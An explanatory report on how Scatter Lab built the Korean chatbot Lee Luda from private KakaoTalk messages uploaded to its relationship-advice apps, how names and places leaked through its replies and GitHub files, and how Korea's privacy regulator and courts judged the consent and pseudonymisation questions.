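# Lee Luda and the KakaoTalk messages: how Scatter Lab used private chats, and how Korea's privacy regulator and courts responded

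## What was Lee Luda, and which apps and laws were involved?

Lee Luda (spelled "Iruda" in some English-language reports) was a Korean-language chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and withdrew it within three weeks. To make the bot sound like a real person, the company had used billions of private messages that people had submitted to two of its older apps for relationship advice. South Korea's privacy regulator penalised the company in April 2021. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded damages to some of the people whose messages the company had used, and Scatter Lab appealed.

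*South Korea*, by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the regulator's decision as the country's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information.

### KakaoTalk, Scatter Lab and the two advice apps

About nine in ten South Koreans use the messaging app KakaoTalk. One account can hold years of a person's exchanges with a partner, relatives, friends and colleagues. A backup function lets users export a conversation as a log. Scatter Lab got its messages from customers who exported their own chats and uploaded them, not from Kakao, the company that runs the app.

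Scatter Lab was founded in 2011 and was still small when the Lee Luda controversy began. The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) put its funding at a little over $5.9 million and named the games company NCSoft and the Japanese investor SoftBank among its backers. The company survived the controversy and launched a rebuilt chatbot, Lee Luda 2.0, in October 2022, as Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. Scatter Lab now reports $34 million in total investment on its recruitment site, where it also presents Zeta, an interactive story service it launched in 2024.

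Science of Love, the better known of the two advice apps, was launched by Scatter Lab in 2016 and promoted as a scientific way to read a relationship. Users exported a KakaoTalk conversation with a partner or someone they hoped to date, uploaded the log and paid about $4.50. The software measured things like each person's average reply time, how often each wrote first, and which phrases and emojis they used. The user then received a report on how much affection the other person appeared to feel. Bu's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* also describes a paid service that turned chat data into a measure of affection.

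Text At also used KakaoTalk conversations. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot Lee Luda popular for sounding natural* (2025) describes both apps as analysing them to offer psychological insights.

Download counts for Science of Love vary. Verdict, a British technology site, gives 7.5 million by 2020, while The Diplomat gives 2.7 million for South Korea and Japan together. The lower figure may cover only South Korea, since about two thirds of the 7.5 million downloads came from Japan.

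Anyone who uploaded a chat log to either app also handed over the messages of everyone else in the chat, who might never have heard of Scatter Lab.

### The chatbot on Facebook Messenger

Scatter Lab's chatbot team presented Lee Luda as a college student who was 163 centimetres tall, and chose a name that sounds like the Korean verb for "achieve" or "realise". Users wrote to it on Facebook Messenger as they would to a friend, and the company encouraged them to build a relationship with it through daily small talk. The chief executive said the aim was a chatbot that people would rather talk to than a human.

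Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* reports that by early January 2021 Lee Luda had more than 320,000 users, of whom about 210,000 were active each day, 85% were teenagers and 12% were in their twenties. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports that the total had passed 750,000 three weeks after launch.

The first complaints in the press were mostly about the bot's conversations, not data. Members of some online communities shared ways to draw the bot into sexual talk, which started an argument about sexual harassment. The bot also expressed disgust when asked about lesbians, black people and other minorities. The outcry helped bring about its suspension.

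A different group, the customers of Science of Love, complained about privacy. They said real names and bank account numbers from private chats were appearing in the bot's conversation, and that nobody had told them their messages would be used in such a product. Choi reported that Scatter Lab said it had de-identified the data, but apologised for not specifically notifying users of the new use. Within days the company said it would discard the bot's database and conversation model, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

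### The data protection law in early 2021

South Korea's general data protection law, the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2020), or PIPA, determined whether Scatter Lab could use the messages. The National Assembly passed a major amendment to it on 9 January 2020, which took effect on 5 August 2020, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's briefing *Korea's PIPC Releases Comprehensive Guidelines on Processing Pseudonymized Data* (2020). The definitions here follow the text in force in early 2021. Lawmakers have since changed the Act again (*Personal Information Protection Act*, 2023), so article numbers may not match the current text.

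Scatter Lab used messages from its apps to develop and run Lee Luda from February 2020 to January 2021, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Part of that period fell before the amendment took effect, and under the amendment's transitional rules, the earlier law governs penalties for acts committed before then.

Article 2 defines personal information as information about a living individual that identifies that person, for instance by full name, resident registration number or image. It also includes information that doesn't identify anyone by itself but could easily be combined with other information to do so. How easy that is depends on the time, cost and technology required, and on how likely anyone is to obtain the other information. For example, the message "just finished my shift at the Hongdae branch, Minji is covering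 tonight" gives no full name, but anyone with the branch's rota could tell who wrote it.

Consent is one of six grounds on which Article 15 allows an organisation to collect personal information. Another is the organisation's own justifiable interest, where that interest clearly outweighs the person's rights. Article 39-3 was stricter for online services. It required them to tell users the purpose, the items of information and the retention period, and to obtain consent. For example, a user who agrees to the sentence "we will analyse this chat log to estimate your partner's affection and delete it after 30 days" knows what the company will take, why, and for how long. The only exceptions were for information needed to perform the service contract where ordinary consent was clearly difficult to get, for calculating fees, and for cases that other laws provide for, so a company's business interest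 was not enough. Article 22 also required a request for consent to set out each matter distinctly and recognisably, and required a parent or other legal representative to consent for a child under 14.

Article 3 of the Personal Information Protection Act forbids an organisation to use personal information beyond the purposes for which it processes it, and Article 18 bars use outside the scope of the original collection. An online service could go beyond that scope only with additional consent or under a special provision in another law. The 2020 amendment loosened this purpose limitation slightly. Article 15(3) allowed use without new consent "within the scope reasonably related to the initial purpose", taking into account any disadvantage to the person and safeguards such as encryption. For example, if someone uploads a chat log to get a report on a boyfriend's feelings, that purpose covers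 measuring how quickly he replies but not printing his messages in an advertisement.

PIPA protects sensitive information more strictly. Article 23 covers ideology, belief, membership of a trade union or political party, political opinions, health, sex life, and other information likely to significantly threaten a person's privacy. An organisation may process this information only if another statute requires or permits it, or if the person consents to it separately from any other consent. For example, the message "The doctor has doubled my antidepressants" contains health information, so a general agreement to have the chat log analysed does not cover it.

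The 2020 amendment added pseudonymised information to the Act. This is personal information that an organisation has altered, by deleting or replacing parts of it, so that it no longer identifies anyone without additional information. A chat log would qualify, for example, if the organisation changed "Minji" to "Person 417" throughout and stored the list linking the two separately, provided that nothing else in the messages identified her. Such data are still personal information. The organisation must keep the linking information separate, and nobody may process the data in order to identify someone. But Article 28-7 removes several of the usual duties and rights, including the duty to destroy information that has served its purpose and a person's right to have it corrected or erased.

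Pseudonymising is attractive because Article 28-2, the scientific research exception, lets an organisation process pseudonymised information without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest. For example, a laboratory could count how often couples use polite verb endings in pseudonymised chat logs without asking each speaker. The Act defines scientific research broadly, including technological development and demonstration, applied research and privately funded research. A company can therefore try to argue that building a commercial product counts as scientific research, as Scatter Lab later did in court. Whatever the research, an organisation that passes pseudonymised information to a third party must leave out anything that could be used to identify a particular person.

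Lawmakers meant this part of the amendment to help data businesses. Chambers' *Korea's data privacy laws amended, paving the way for big data services* (2020) described the changes as largely freeing up the use of pseudonymised data. The exception was less than five months old when Lee Luda went online.

### The regulator

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) enforces PIPA. A commission of that name had existed for years, but until August 2020 the Ministry of the Interior and Safety and the Korea Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, held much of the responsibility for personal data. The amendment moved those duties and some of the officials to the PIPC. It also made the PIPC a central administrative agency that could investigate violations, order corrections and impose financial penalties in its own name. On 24 September 2020 the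 PIPC issued detailed guidelines on pseudonymised data, as Shin & Kim noted. It opened its inquiry into Scatter Lab on 12 January 2021, just over five months after gaining its new powers.

The PIPC sits under the Prime Minister, but the Act requires it to work independently and exempts its investigations from the Prime Minister's general power to supervise agencies. Its nine commissioners serve three-year terms and may not engage in political activities. Chambers called the new body "largely independent". The qualifier is fair because six of the nine seats come from the government's side. The Prime Minister proposes two commissioners, the chairperson proposes two more and the president's party recommends another two.

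### Timeline

Reports differ by a day on when the service began and ended. The Diplomat gives 22 December and 11 January, while *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, an interview from August 2021, gives 23 December and 12 January. Most other reports also put the launch on 23 December.

- 2016: Scatter Lab launches Science of Love.
- October 2019: Scatter Lab posts AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with real message sentences among the files.
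- February 2020: Scatter Lab starts using messages from Text At and Science of Love to develop Lee Luda.
- 5 August 2020: The amended PIPA takes effect, and the PIPC becomes a central agency.
- 23 December 2020: Lee Luda opens to the public on Facebook Messenger.
- 10 January 2021: News reports carry protests by Science of Love users about their private chats.
- 11 January 2021: App users open a chat room to prepare a joint lawsuit, Bu reports.
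- 12 January 2021: Scatter Lab suspends the chatbot.
- 12 January 2021: The PIPC opens its investigation.
- 12 January 2021: A petition to the president's office demands disposal of the data, according to Asia Economy's *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed*.
- 15 January 2021: Scatter Lab announces that it will discard the bot's database and model.
- April 2021: Users sue Scatter Lab for damages.
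- 28 April 2021: The PIPC imposes penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900).
- 27 October 2022: Scatter Lab officially launches Lee Luda 2.0 on its own platform.
- 12 June 2025: The Seoul Eastern District Court rules partly in the users' favour.
- July 2025: Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Scatter Lab has appealed.
- April 2026: The law firm tracker entry Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* still lists the judgment as under appeal, the latest known stage.

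## How did private KakaoTalk messages become the chatbot's replies?

Lee Luda replied with sentences that women in their twenties had typed to other people on KakaoTalk, rather than composing its own. Each time a user wrote to it, a language model selected a reply from a store of about 100 million of these sentences. Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion sentences from its two advice apps so that it could select one that suited the conversation.

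### From an exported chat to 9.4 billion sentences

The chat logs that customers uploaded to Science of Love and Text At had to contain both people's messages so that the report could show who wrote first and how fast each person replied. Scatter Lab kept the messages after delivering the report. According to Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, the lack of proper consent from customers' partners soon became one of the main complaints.

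*Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) reports that Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion conversation sentences from about 600,000 users to train its algorithms, according to the PIPC's investigation. That is an average of roughly 15,700 sentences per user. A couple who exchanged 40 sentences a day would take about 13 months to write that many.

The word "users" suggests that the 600,000 are the customers who uploaded logs. If so, Scatter Lab probably held messages from many more people, because in a chat between two people, about half of those 15,700 sentences would be the other person's. Doubling the 600,000 wouldn't give the true number, since some of the chat partners were no doubt customers too.

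Scatter Lab's publicity used a rounder figure of 10 billion, and reports differ on what it counted. Choi refers to conversation data points, while Slate's *A South Korean Chatbot Scandal Shows the Threat A.I. Presents to Privacy* (2021) reports "more than 10 billion conversations". The figure makes sense only as a count of single messages or sentences, since the 600,000 users would otherwise have had to upload more than 16,000 conversations each. Counted that way, it is close to the PIPC's figure.

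Accounts also differ on the dates. The PIPC's findings mention February 2020 to January 2021, which Park's Korean text clearly identifies as the period when Scatter Lab used the messages, not when it collected them. English summaries can leave the impression that the messages were collected in that period. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, puts the dates directly after the words "collected by its apps".

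The company's earlier work supports Park's reading. In 2019, Kim gave a talk at the programmers' conference PyCon Korea titled *100억건의 카카오톡 데이터로 똑똑한 일상대화 인공지능 만들기* ("Building a smart everyday-conversation AI with 10 billion items of KakaoTalk data"), so Scatter Lab already had a collection of about that size before 2020. Some of the messages could be much older, since Science of Love opened in 2016 and customers could upload logs that went back years.

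### Training the language model

Scatter Lab was training models on KakaoTalk messages before it made Lee Luda. *이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a set of slides from Hanyang University in Seoul, reviews the company's technical work from its earlier Pingpong system onwards. The central component was Dialogue-BERT, Scatter Lab's 2019 version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT converts text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the words mean in context.

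Most Korean versions of BERT were trained on more formal writing, such as encyclopedia articles and news, but Scatter Lab found that a model trained only on dialogue worked best for small talk. Yoon contrasts a Wikipedia entry on the sixteenth-century admiral Yi Sun-sin with a chat in which two hungry friends agree to go for spicy rice cakes. The chat is full of slang, missing spaces and the Korean equivalent of "lol", so a model trained only on the encyclopedia would reply poorly to it.

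The model trained on exercises that people did not have to grade. In one, the software hid some words in a chat and the model had to predict them. For example, it should predict "hungry" in "I'm so [hidden], shall we get rice cakes?" In another, the model received two passages and had to predict whether the second really followed the first. Scatter Lab also added a marker at each change of speaker so the model could learn how one person's message leads to another's. These exercises depended on having both sides of the conversation.

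Yoon's figures show how much the model grew in the year before the launch:

| | 2019 model | 2020 model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 32 gigabytes | 400 gigabytes |
| Parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) | about 100 million | about 400 million |
| Conversation it could take into account | 5 turns | 10 turns |

The 400 gigabytes fit the PIPC's count of 9.4 billion sentences fairly well. That is about 43 bytes per sentence, or around 14 Korean characters if each takes the usual three bytes, which is a plausible length for a chat message.

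After this general training, Scatter Lab adapted the 2019 model to three ways of finding a reply:

- Query similarity: the model compares the user's message with messages already on file. If someone asks "What shall we have for dinner tonight?" and the file contains "What's for dinner?", the bot gives the reply stored with it, such as "How about black bean noodles?"
- Reply matching: the model skips the stored question and scores each stored reply by how well it would follow the user's message.
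- Reaction classification: the model assigns the message to one of 1,384 preset types of reaction, such as "sounds good" or "thank you".

Yoon rates query similarity highest for quality, but it covers the fewest situations because it needs a close match in the stored data. Reaction classification can handle almost any situation but gives the blandest answers. Reply matching falls between the two in both quality and coverage. Scatter Lab's *Introduction to Dialog System* (2019) confirms that Pingpong used a reply matching model and a reaction model.

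The same company slides describe how developers can test such a system by choosing the answer they want in advance, then checking how high the model ranks it. If the wanted answers to three messages rank first, third and tenth, the score is the average of 1, 1/3 and 1/10, or about 0.48. This tests how well a sentence fits the conversation but doesn't check whether the sentence is private.

### Picking one sentence out of 100 million

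Scatter Lab built the response database for the live service. According to Park, it held about 100 million KakaoTalk sentences by women in their twenties, about 1% of the 9.4 billion, and Lee Luda replied by selecting one of them. The choice of women in their twenties matched the bot's persona, a 20-year-old student, and it also meant that one group supplied nearly everything the bot said. It is unclear from Park's summary whether all of these women were customers of the apps or some were customers' partners.

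Engineers call this method retrieval. *KU-Bot* (Lee and Min, 2018), a paper on a chatbot for students at Konkuk University, defines a retrieval model as one that picks a suitable response by comparing the user's message with predefined sentences. The alternative is generation, which ChatGPT uses, where the model composes a new sentence one word or part of a word at a time.

Lee Luda's predefined sentences came from private chats, but such sentences can come from other sources. For example, a bank might have its staff write 500 approved answers for a customer-service bot without harming anyone's privacy.

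Yoon's account of the 2020 design, the one closest to the December launch, has these steps:

1. The software takes the user's latest message together with the preceding turns of the conversation.
2. Dialogue-BERT converts them into a vector.
3. The software compares that vector with the vectors of the sentences in the response database and retrieves the closest ones as candidates.
4. A selection model scores the candidates more carefully.
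5. The bot sends the candidate with the highest score.

Step 3 compares two vectors *u* and *v* by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|). It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Earlier versions relied on word frequencies, which work badly when two people express the same thought in different words. With vectors, "I'm starving" can match a sentence about dinner even if they share no words.

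The scoring in step 4 has to be fast, because users won't wait long for small talk. Scatter Lab's seminar slides *Poly-encoders* (February 2020) compare the options. A cross-encoder processes the conversation and a candidate together, which is accurate but too slow for a live service. A bi-encoder processes them separately and compares the results, which is less accurate but faster, because the company can prepare the vectors for stored sentences in advance. A poly-encoder is a compromise between the two, and Yoon lists an improved version as Lee Luda's selection model.

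### An invented example

If a user writes to Lee Luda, "I can't sleep. What are you doing?", the software might retrieve three candidate replies from the response database, and the selection model then scores them.

| Stored sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "Just got home from the bakery in Mangwon, my feet are killing me" | 0.92 |
| "Lying in bed looking at my phone" | 0.85 |
| "Happy birthday!! Did you get the cake?" | 0.02 |

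Each score is a separate estimate of whether that sentence would make a good next message, so the scores don't add up to 1. The birthday greeting makes no sense here, but the other two sentences do. The bot sends the one about the bakery because it has the highest score, 0.92.

Suppose a real woman typed that sentence to her boyfriend in 2018, and he uploaded their chat to Science of Love to find out how much she liked him. Two years later, the chatbot sends her sentence word for word to the teenager, because the system doesn't rewrite stored messages before displaying them. The teenager takes it as a line from a fictional student. The woman has no way of knowing that the bot sent it, though her boyfriend would recognise it if he saw it.

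If the teenager asks "Which bakery?", the software searches again and may return a sentence written by a different woman. A long conversation with Lee Luda could therefore contain the words of dozens of people. This makes it harder to piece together one person's life from the replies, but a single sentence can still reveal something private.

The way Scatter Lab tuned the selection model may have made such sentences more likely to appear. Yoon notes that the company used labels based on the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), a measure for which people judge whether a reply makes sense and whether it is specific to the conversation. "I don't know" makes sense after almost any question but is hardly ever specific. Favouring specific replies makes a chatbot more interesting, and it probably also favours sentences that mention a place, a job or a friend.

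### Why Scatter Lab used retrieval

Retrieval had practical advantages for a small company. Yoon points out that a fairly small model can hold a good conversation if its response database is good. Developers can also delete a bad reply from the database, and the bot will never send it again. A generative model has no such list to edit, so its replies are harder to control. The drawback of retrieval is that the quality of the replies depends on the database, which costs money to clean.

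Scatter Lab had to rely on automatic filters because 100 million sentences were too many to clean by hand. A person checking one sentence a second, eight hours a day, would need more than nine years to read them all once. The bot was also used so heavily that even rare filtering mistakes mattered. According to Choi, users had held 70 million conversations with it by early January 2021. Even if that figure counts single messages, a filter that missed one private detail in 100,000 replies would have let hundreds through.

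Generating replies would have reduced this problem but not removed it, because a generative model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them. Lee reported that Lee Luda 2.0 uses a generative model called Luda Gen 1.

### What Scatter Lab removed from the messages

Scatter Lab and the PIPC gave conflicting accounts of whether the training data had been de-identified. On 11 January 2021, the day before it suspended the service, the company told reporters that all the training data had been de-identified. It said it had deleted names, phone numbers, addresses, numerals and English text, Bu reported. In April the PIPC found that Scatter Lab had taken no steps to delete or encrypt the names, mobile phone numbers and addresses in the 9.4 billion sentences before training on them, according to Park.

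The two statements can't both be true of the training data. The PIPC's statement is stronger evidence because it followed an investigation of about 100 days that included a visit to the company's office, while Scatter Lab was responding to angry customers within days of the first complaints. The company may have filtered the response database and then described all its data the same way, but its claim was specifically about the training data.

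Less is certain about the response database. Yoon writes that Scatter Lab removed duplicate sentences, low-quality sentences and those that did not fit the persona. These filters were meant to improve the conversation. They would have removed "My husband is picking up the kids", since Lee Luda was a student, but the sentence about the bakery would have passed all three.

The company said on 15 January that the database had been de-identified and consisted of independent sentences, so it held nothing that could identify a person, Asia Economy reported. However, the introduction to Park's case note lists the sharing of response database messages without pseudonymisation as one of the violations. The note's detailed account of the findings does not repeat this. It links the failure to delete or encrypt to the training data, and the finding on pseudonymised information to the sample files on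 GitHub. It seems safest to conclude that Scatter Lab filtered the response database, but incompletely.

Cho reported that Scatter Lab admitted its automatic filter had missed some real names in the GitHub files.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid in chat logs. A company can delete phone numbers from a customer database in seconds because they are all in one column, but personal details can appear anywhere in a chat and in any form. Park thinks it is very difficult in practice to find and remove them all. Names are harder to detect in Korean because it has no capital letters and many given names are also ordinary words. "Haneul", for example, is a name that also means "sky", so a filter that removes the name by deleting the word every time will also damage harmless remarks about the weather.

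Deleting numerals has similar limits. It removes a phone number written in digits but misses one spelled out in words, and it doesn't remove nicknames, workplaces or illnesses. Splitting the logs into single sentences helps a little more, because a stranger can't read the earlier messages to see who was talking. But a sentence like "Minji from the Hongdae branch is pregnant" would still identify someone and reveal something private about her.

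Scatter Lab also argued that personal information could not leak because the AI stored data as vectors. That argument applies to Dialogue-BERT, which produced vectors and scores in the live service. A name left in its training data could not reach a user that way, although Scatter Lab had still used the person's message. But the response database had to hold readable text for the bot to send. Science of Love customers reported real names and addresses in Lee Luda's replies. The filter had most likely missed these in the stored sentences.

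## What personal information was exposed, and how?

The best-documented exposure was on GitHub, where Scatter Lab published 1,431 sentences from real messages, containing given names and neighbourhoods. Lee Luda's replies very probably exposed names too. Users also reported seeing addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers, but there is no confirmed case of a reply identifying a particular person. A former employee alleged that staff had shared customers' intimate conversations within the company, but the regulator's findings do not include this claim.

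### The bot's replies

Reports of personal details in the chatbot's replies began on 10 January 2021 and were based on what users said. Choi reported complaints about real names, bank account numbers and the names of account holders. The next day Bu added detailed addresses. Yonhap, in *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021), reported more cautiously that some users claimed "names and banks" had come up in conversation. On 22 January Kang, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, mentioned phone numbers. By February Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, stated as fact that the bot had given out app users' names, addresses and account numbers.

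Scatter Lab's explanation changed during that first week. On 11 January, the company maintained that no identifying information had leaked because it had deleted names, numbers and English text, according to Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. By 13 January, it conceded that its filter had missed some real names, depending on the context, Yonhap reported. On 15 January, it again said that the bot's database held no identifiable data, according to Asia Economy.

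The deletions that Scatter Lab described would have worked better on some details than on others:

| Detail in the replies | Reported by | Would the deletions have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | Choi, Bu, Yonhap, Kim | Only if the filter recognised the word as a name |
| Addresses | Bu, Kang, Kim | The numbers, but not necessarily the building or neighbourhood |
| Bank account numbers | Choi, Kim | Yes, if the writer used digits |
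| Phone numbers | Kang | Yes, if the writer used digits |
| Names of banks | Yonhap | Usually not |

The reports of exposed names are the most credible, because the company admitted that its filter missed some. Parts of addresses were probably exposed too. Deleting the digits from "Sunflower Apartments, building 103, unit 1502" leaves the name of the apartment complex, which a user who saw it in a reply could reasonably call an address.

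Complete account and phone numbers are harder to explain, because the bot couldn't have sent an account number in figures if Scatter Lab had deleted every digit. Either the deletion sometimes failed, or people had spelled the numbers out, or users saw less than a full number. For example, a reply that mentioned a bank and a person's name could easily have become "bank details" as the story spread. The PIPC's findings don't show which of these happened. Jo's summary of them gives counts of the names and places in the GitHub files but no such count for the bot's replies.

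Bu also reported claims by some users that when they typed an ex-partner's pet name, Lee Luda answered in much the same tone as the ex. An unusual pet name might have led the bot to a stored sentence that the ex had written. This is possible only if the ex was a woman in her twenties, because the response database contained nobody else's messages. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since an ordinary endearment would draw an affectionate reply from almost any couple's chat, and many couples sound alike. A similar tone is therefore weak evidence of a leak, much weaker than an exact sentence that the user could find in an old chat log.

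Even when a reply contained a real name, the user did not necessarily learn whose it was. If the bot wrote "Minsu, are you asleep?", the user would know only that some woman had once written to someone named Minsu, a common name in South Korea. The name could also belong to someone outside the original chat, such as a colleague or teacher the couple were discussing.

Checking a suspected leak meant searching the response database for the sentence and tracing it back to the original log. Kang reported that users preparing a lawsuit asked a court to preserve both the bot's database of 100 million sentences and the original collection, which the report put at 10 billion messages. They feared they might be unable to prove their losses if Scatter Lab destroyed the bot's database, as it planned to do after the investigation. By the evening of 21 January, 286 people had applied to join the case.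 Their request conflicted with the demands of other angry users, who wanted the company to destroy the data as soon as possible.

### The files on GitHub

Scatter Lab doesn't dispute the exposure on GitHub. From October 2019 to January 2021, the company had AI models and real KakaoTalk sentences on the site. The first files went up before it had begun developing Lee Luda, so people whose messages were in the files could have lost privacy even if the chatbot had never opened to the public.

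According to the PIPC's findings, which Park and Jo both report, the published material contained:

- 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences
- 22 given names, without surnames
- 34 place names
- the gender of speakers
- the relationship between the people in the chat, such as friends or lovers

Some of the sentences reportedly contained medical details as well, although these are not in the PIPC's list.

According to Cho, Scatter Lab described the files as samples for internal testing, drawn from 100 chat sessions and containing about 1,700 sentences. It isn't clear why the PIPC counted fewer. The two may have divided messages into sentences differently, or the PIPC may have left out duplicates. It matters more that the samples came from sessions, which are normally continuous stretches of conversation. These would have averaged 14 to 17 sentences each, depending on whose count is used. A reader of the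 files could probably follow who was answering whom, which a chatbot user could not do from one isolated reply.

Accounts of the place names contradict each other. The Future of Privacy Forum's English summary describes them as 34 locations "excluding districts and neighborhoods", but according to Park's Korean note and Jo, the places were at the level of the *gu* and the *dong*. A *gu* is an urban district, which in Seoul typically has several hundred thousand residents, and a *dong* is a neighbourhood within it, often with around 20,000. The Korean version is almost certainly right. The PIPC's description of the names includes a similar bracket, "surnames not included", and whoever wrote the English summary probably applied that exclusion to the places by mistake.

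This changes how much the files revealed, because many women could be "Sora in Seoul" but only a few could be "Sora in Mangwon-dong".

Cho reported that Scatter Lab admitted its filter had missed some names, apologised for exposing "potentially sensitive information" and made the GitHub page private. Its chief executive said the company had not known about the problem until it checked its files after the controversy began. Making the page private stopped new visitors from reading the messages but could not remove copies people had already downloaded. Neither Cho nor Jo gives a number of downloads, so anywhere from a handful of developers to thousands could have read the messages.

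The PIPC treated the publication as a breach of the rules on pseudonymised information because the company had given unspecified outsiders details that could help identify people.

The GitHub figures also help estimate how many names the bot could have sent to users. The GitHub text contained one given name for every 65 sentences, even after automatic filtering. At the same rate, the 100 million sentences in the response database would have included about 1.5 million names. This estimate is rough because 100 sessions are a small sample and the live service may have had a better filter. But even if that filter had missed only a hundredth as many names, about 15,000 would have remained for the bot to send, so users probably saw some.

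### The allegation of sharing inside the company

A former employee alleged that Scatter Lab staff had shared customers' intimate conversations with one another. If true, this would have been a serious breach of trust even if no message left the company, because customers had uploaded their chats for software to analyse and had no reason to expect employees to read them for amusement or out of curiosity.

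It would have been technically possible for staff to share conversations in the way the former employee described. The PIPC's findings suggest that an employee with access to the training messages could have read them with the personal details intact. Some access is also normal, because developers have to look at examples to find out why a model is failing. None of this is evidence that the sharing happened.

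Cho reported that Scatter Lab promised on 13 January to set up a fact-finding committee to investigate all the disputed matters, provide more security training, and create a permanent data protection system involving outside experts. Even a clear denial from such a committee would be limited evidence, because the company would be investigating its own staff.

The official decisions don't support the allegation. None of the violations in Jo's account of the PIPC's decision concerns sharing among employees. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, the June 2025 judgment was based on consent, pseudonymisation and the scientific research exception. This doesn't prove the former employee wrong, because a regulator can leave out a claim for lack of evidence or because it concentrated on other matters. The allegation remains unproven, though, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence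 about GitHub, where the company admitted the facts and the PIPC counted the names.

### Recognising someone from context

Scatter Lab's defence focused on details that would let a stranger find someone, such as a full name or phone number, but an acquaintance can often identify a person without either.

In an invented example, a friend asks Han Sora on KakaoTalk whether she is coming to rowing practice in Mangwon-dong. Sora answers, "I've told the coach I'm out until summer because of my kidneys." She has told the rest of the team that she is busy with exams. Scatter Lab's software deletes her surname and looks for phone numbers, but there are none.

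If the company publishes the exchange with labels for gender and relationship, a stranger can narrow it down to a woman called Sora with a connection to Mangwon-dong. Suppose that 20,000 people live there, half of them women, and that one woman in 500 has that name. That leaves 20 candidates, assuming she lives in the neighbourhood where she rows. The stranger would have to do more work to identify her, and probably wouldn't bother.

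Her teammates could identify her without searching, because they know one Sora who stopped rowing that spring. They would then also know about her kidneys. Deleting "Sora" might not help, because a teammate could still recognise her from the sport, the coach and the timing. The sentence about the coach is enough to identify her, so she would face the same risk if the chatbot sent only that sentence. To prevent this, the company would have to remove the details about rowing and her illness, which are most of the message.

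A Korean dispute over dog farms shows that partly hidden names can be recovered. *전국 개농장 지도에 항의전화 쏟아졌다…법원 “가명 처리 개농장 국감 자료도 개인정보 유출”*, 안's 2026 newspaper report on the resulting lawsuit, describes how a member of the National Assembly gave an animal protection group a government list of the farms, with all but the first character of each name hidden. The group worked out the real names and put them on an online map with addresses and any legal violations. Most of the farm names were the owners' own names. An industry association said hundreds of protest calls a day followed. Two courts awarded 100,000 won to each of the 20 owners who sued, and the group has appealed to the Supreme Court.

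Those owners were easier to identify than most people in the KakaoTalk messages would be, because the list included their addresses and the group was looking for them. In both cases, hiding part of a name offered little protection once readers could combine the rest with other information.

How likely an acquaintance was to see a particular message depended on where it appeared. Each of Lee Luda's replies was drawn from 100 million sentences and sent to one user, so Sora's teammate was very unlikely to receive that message. With more than 750,000 users, though, it was much more likely that at least one would recognise someone they knew. On GitHub, a developer could have read all 1,431 sentences in an afternoon, and one who knew a speaker would have had a good chance of noticing.

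Scatter Lab partly acknowledged the problem in its statement of 11 January. Bu reported that the company promised to improve how it handled content that might seem sensitive, even when that content could not be used to identify anyone.

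## Had the people in the conversations agreed to this use?

The PIPC decided that customers who uploaded chats to Science of Love and Text At had not validly consented to their use for a chatbot like Lee Luda, even though they had accepted privacy policies that mentioned "new service development". The other people in those chats had not accepted these policies, and the PIPC did not settle whether Scatter Lab had needed their consent too.

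### What customers accepted by logging in

The privacy policies of both apps listed "new service development" as one use of the information Scatter Lab collected. The company did not ask customers about this separately. Science of Love displayed the sentence "By logging in, you agree to the privacy policy", according to Choi Seok-jin's *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*. Scatter Lab then counted each login as consent to use that customer's messages for Lee Luda, Park writes.

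A customer could log in, upload a chat, pay and read her report without learning that her messages might also go into another product. To learn that, she had to open the privacy policy, find the phrase and guess what the new service might be. She could not refuse that one use and still get the report. Kim likewise criticized the company for notifying users without giving them a choice.

Four civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, objected to the login sentence on 13 January 2021. They argued that PIPA requires a company to get separate consent for each item, so one sentence covering the whole policy was not enough. A week later, three of the groups filed a complaint with the PIPC. They suspected Scatter Lab of using data beyond what users had agreed to, according to the Korea Herald article *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021).

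### Scatter Lab's defence

Scatter Lab apologised for not telling users specifically about the new use. But Cho reported that the company maintained there was "no legal issue" with the consent itself.

That position is defensible. The phrase was in the policy, and a chatbot is plainly a new service. The collection was not secret either, since Scatter Lab promoted the 10 billion messages in its publicity and at a programmers' conference. Anyone who objected could ask the company to delete their data.

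The wording was also common in the industry. Park explains that companies describe the purpose in abstract terms because they seldom know, when they collect messages or recordings, what they will later want to build with them, and it is hard to go back and ask everyone again. Five years after the decision, the PIPC (2026) acknowledged in a consultation notice that superficial consent practices persist and that people have a limited understanding of privacy policies. A company that used the common wording in 2016 could fairly say that nobody had told it the wording did not secure consent.

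Specialists took the defence seriously. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, PIPC chairman Yoon Jong-in said that even the experts had disagreed and that the commission had debated the case more intensely than any previous case.

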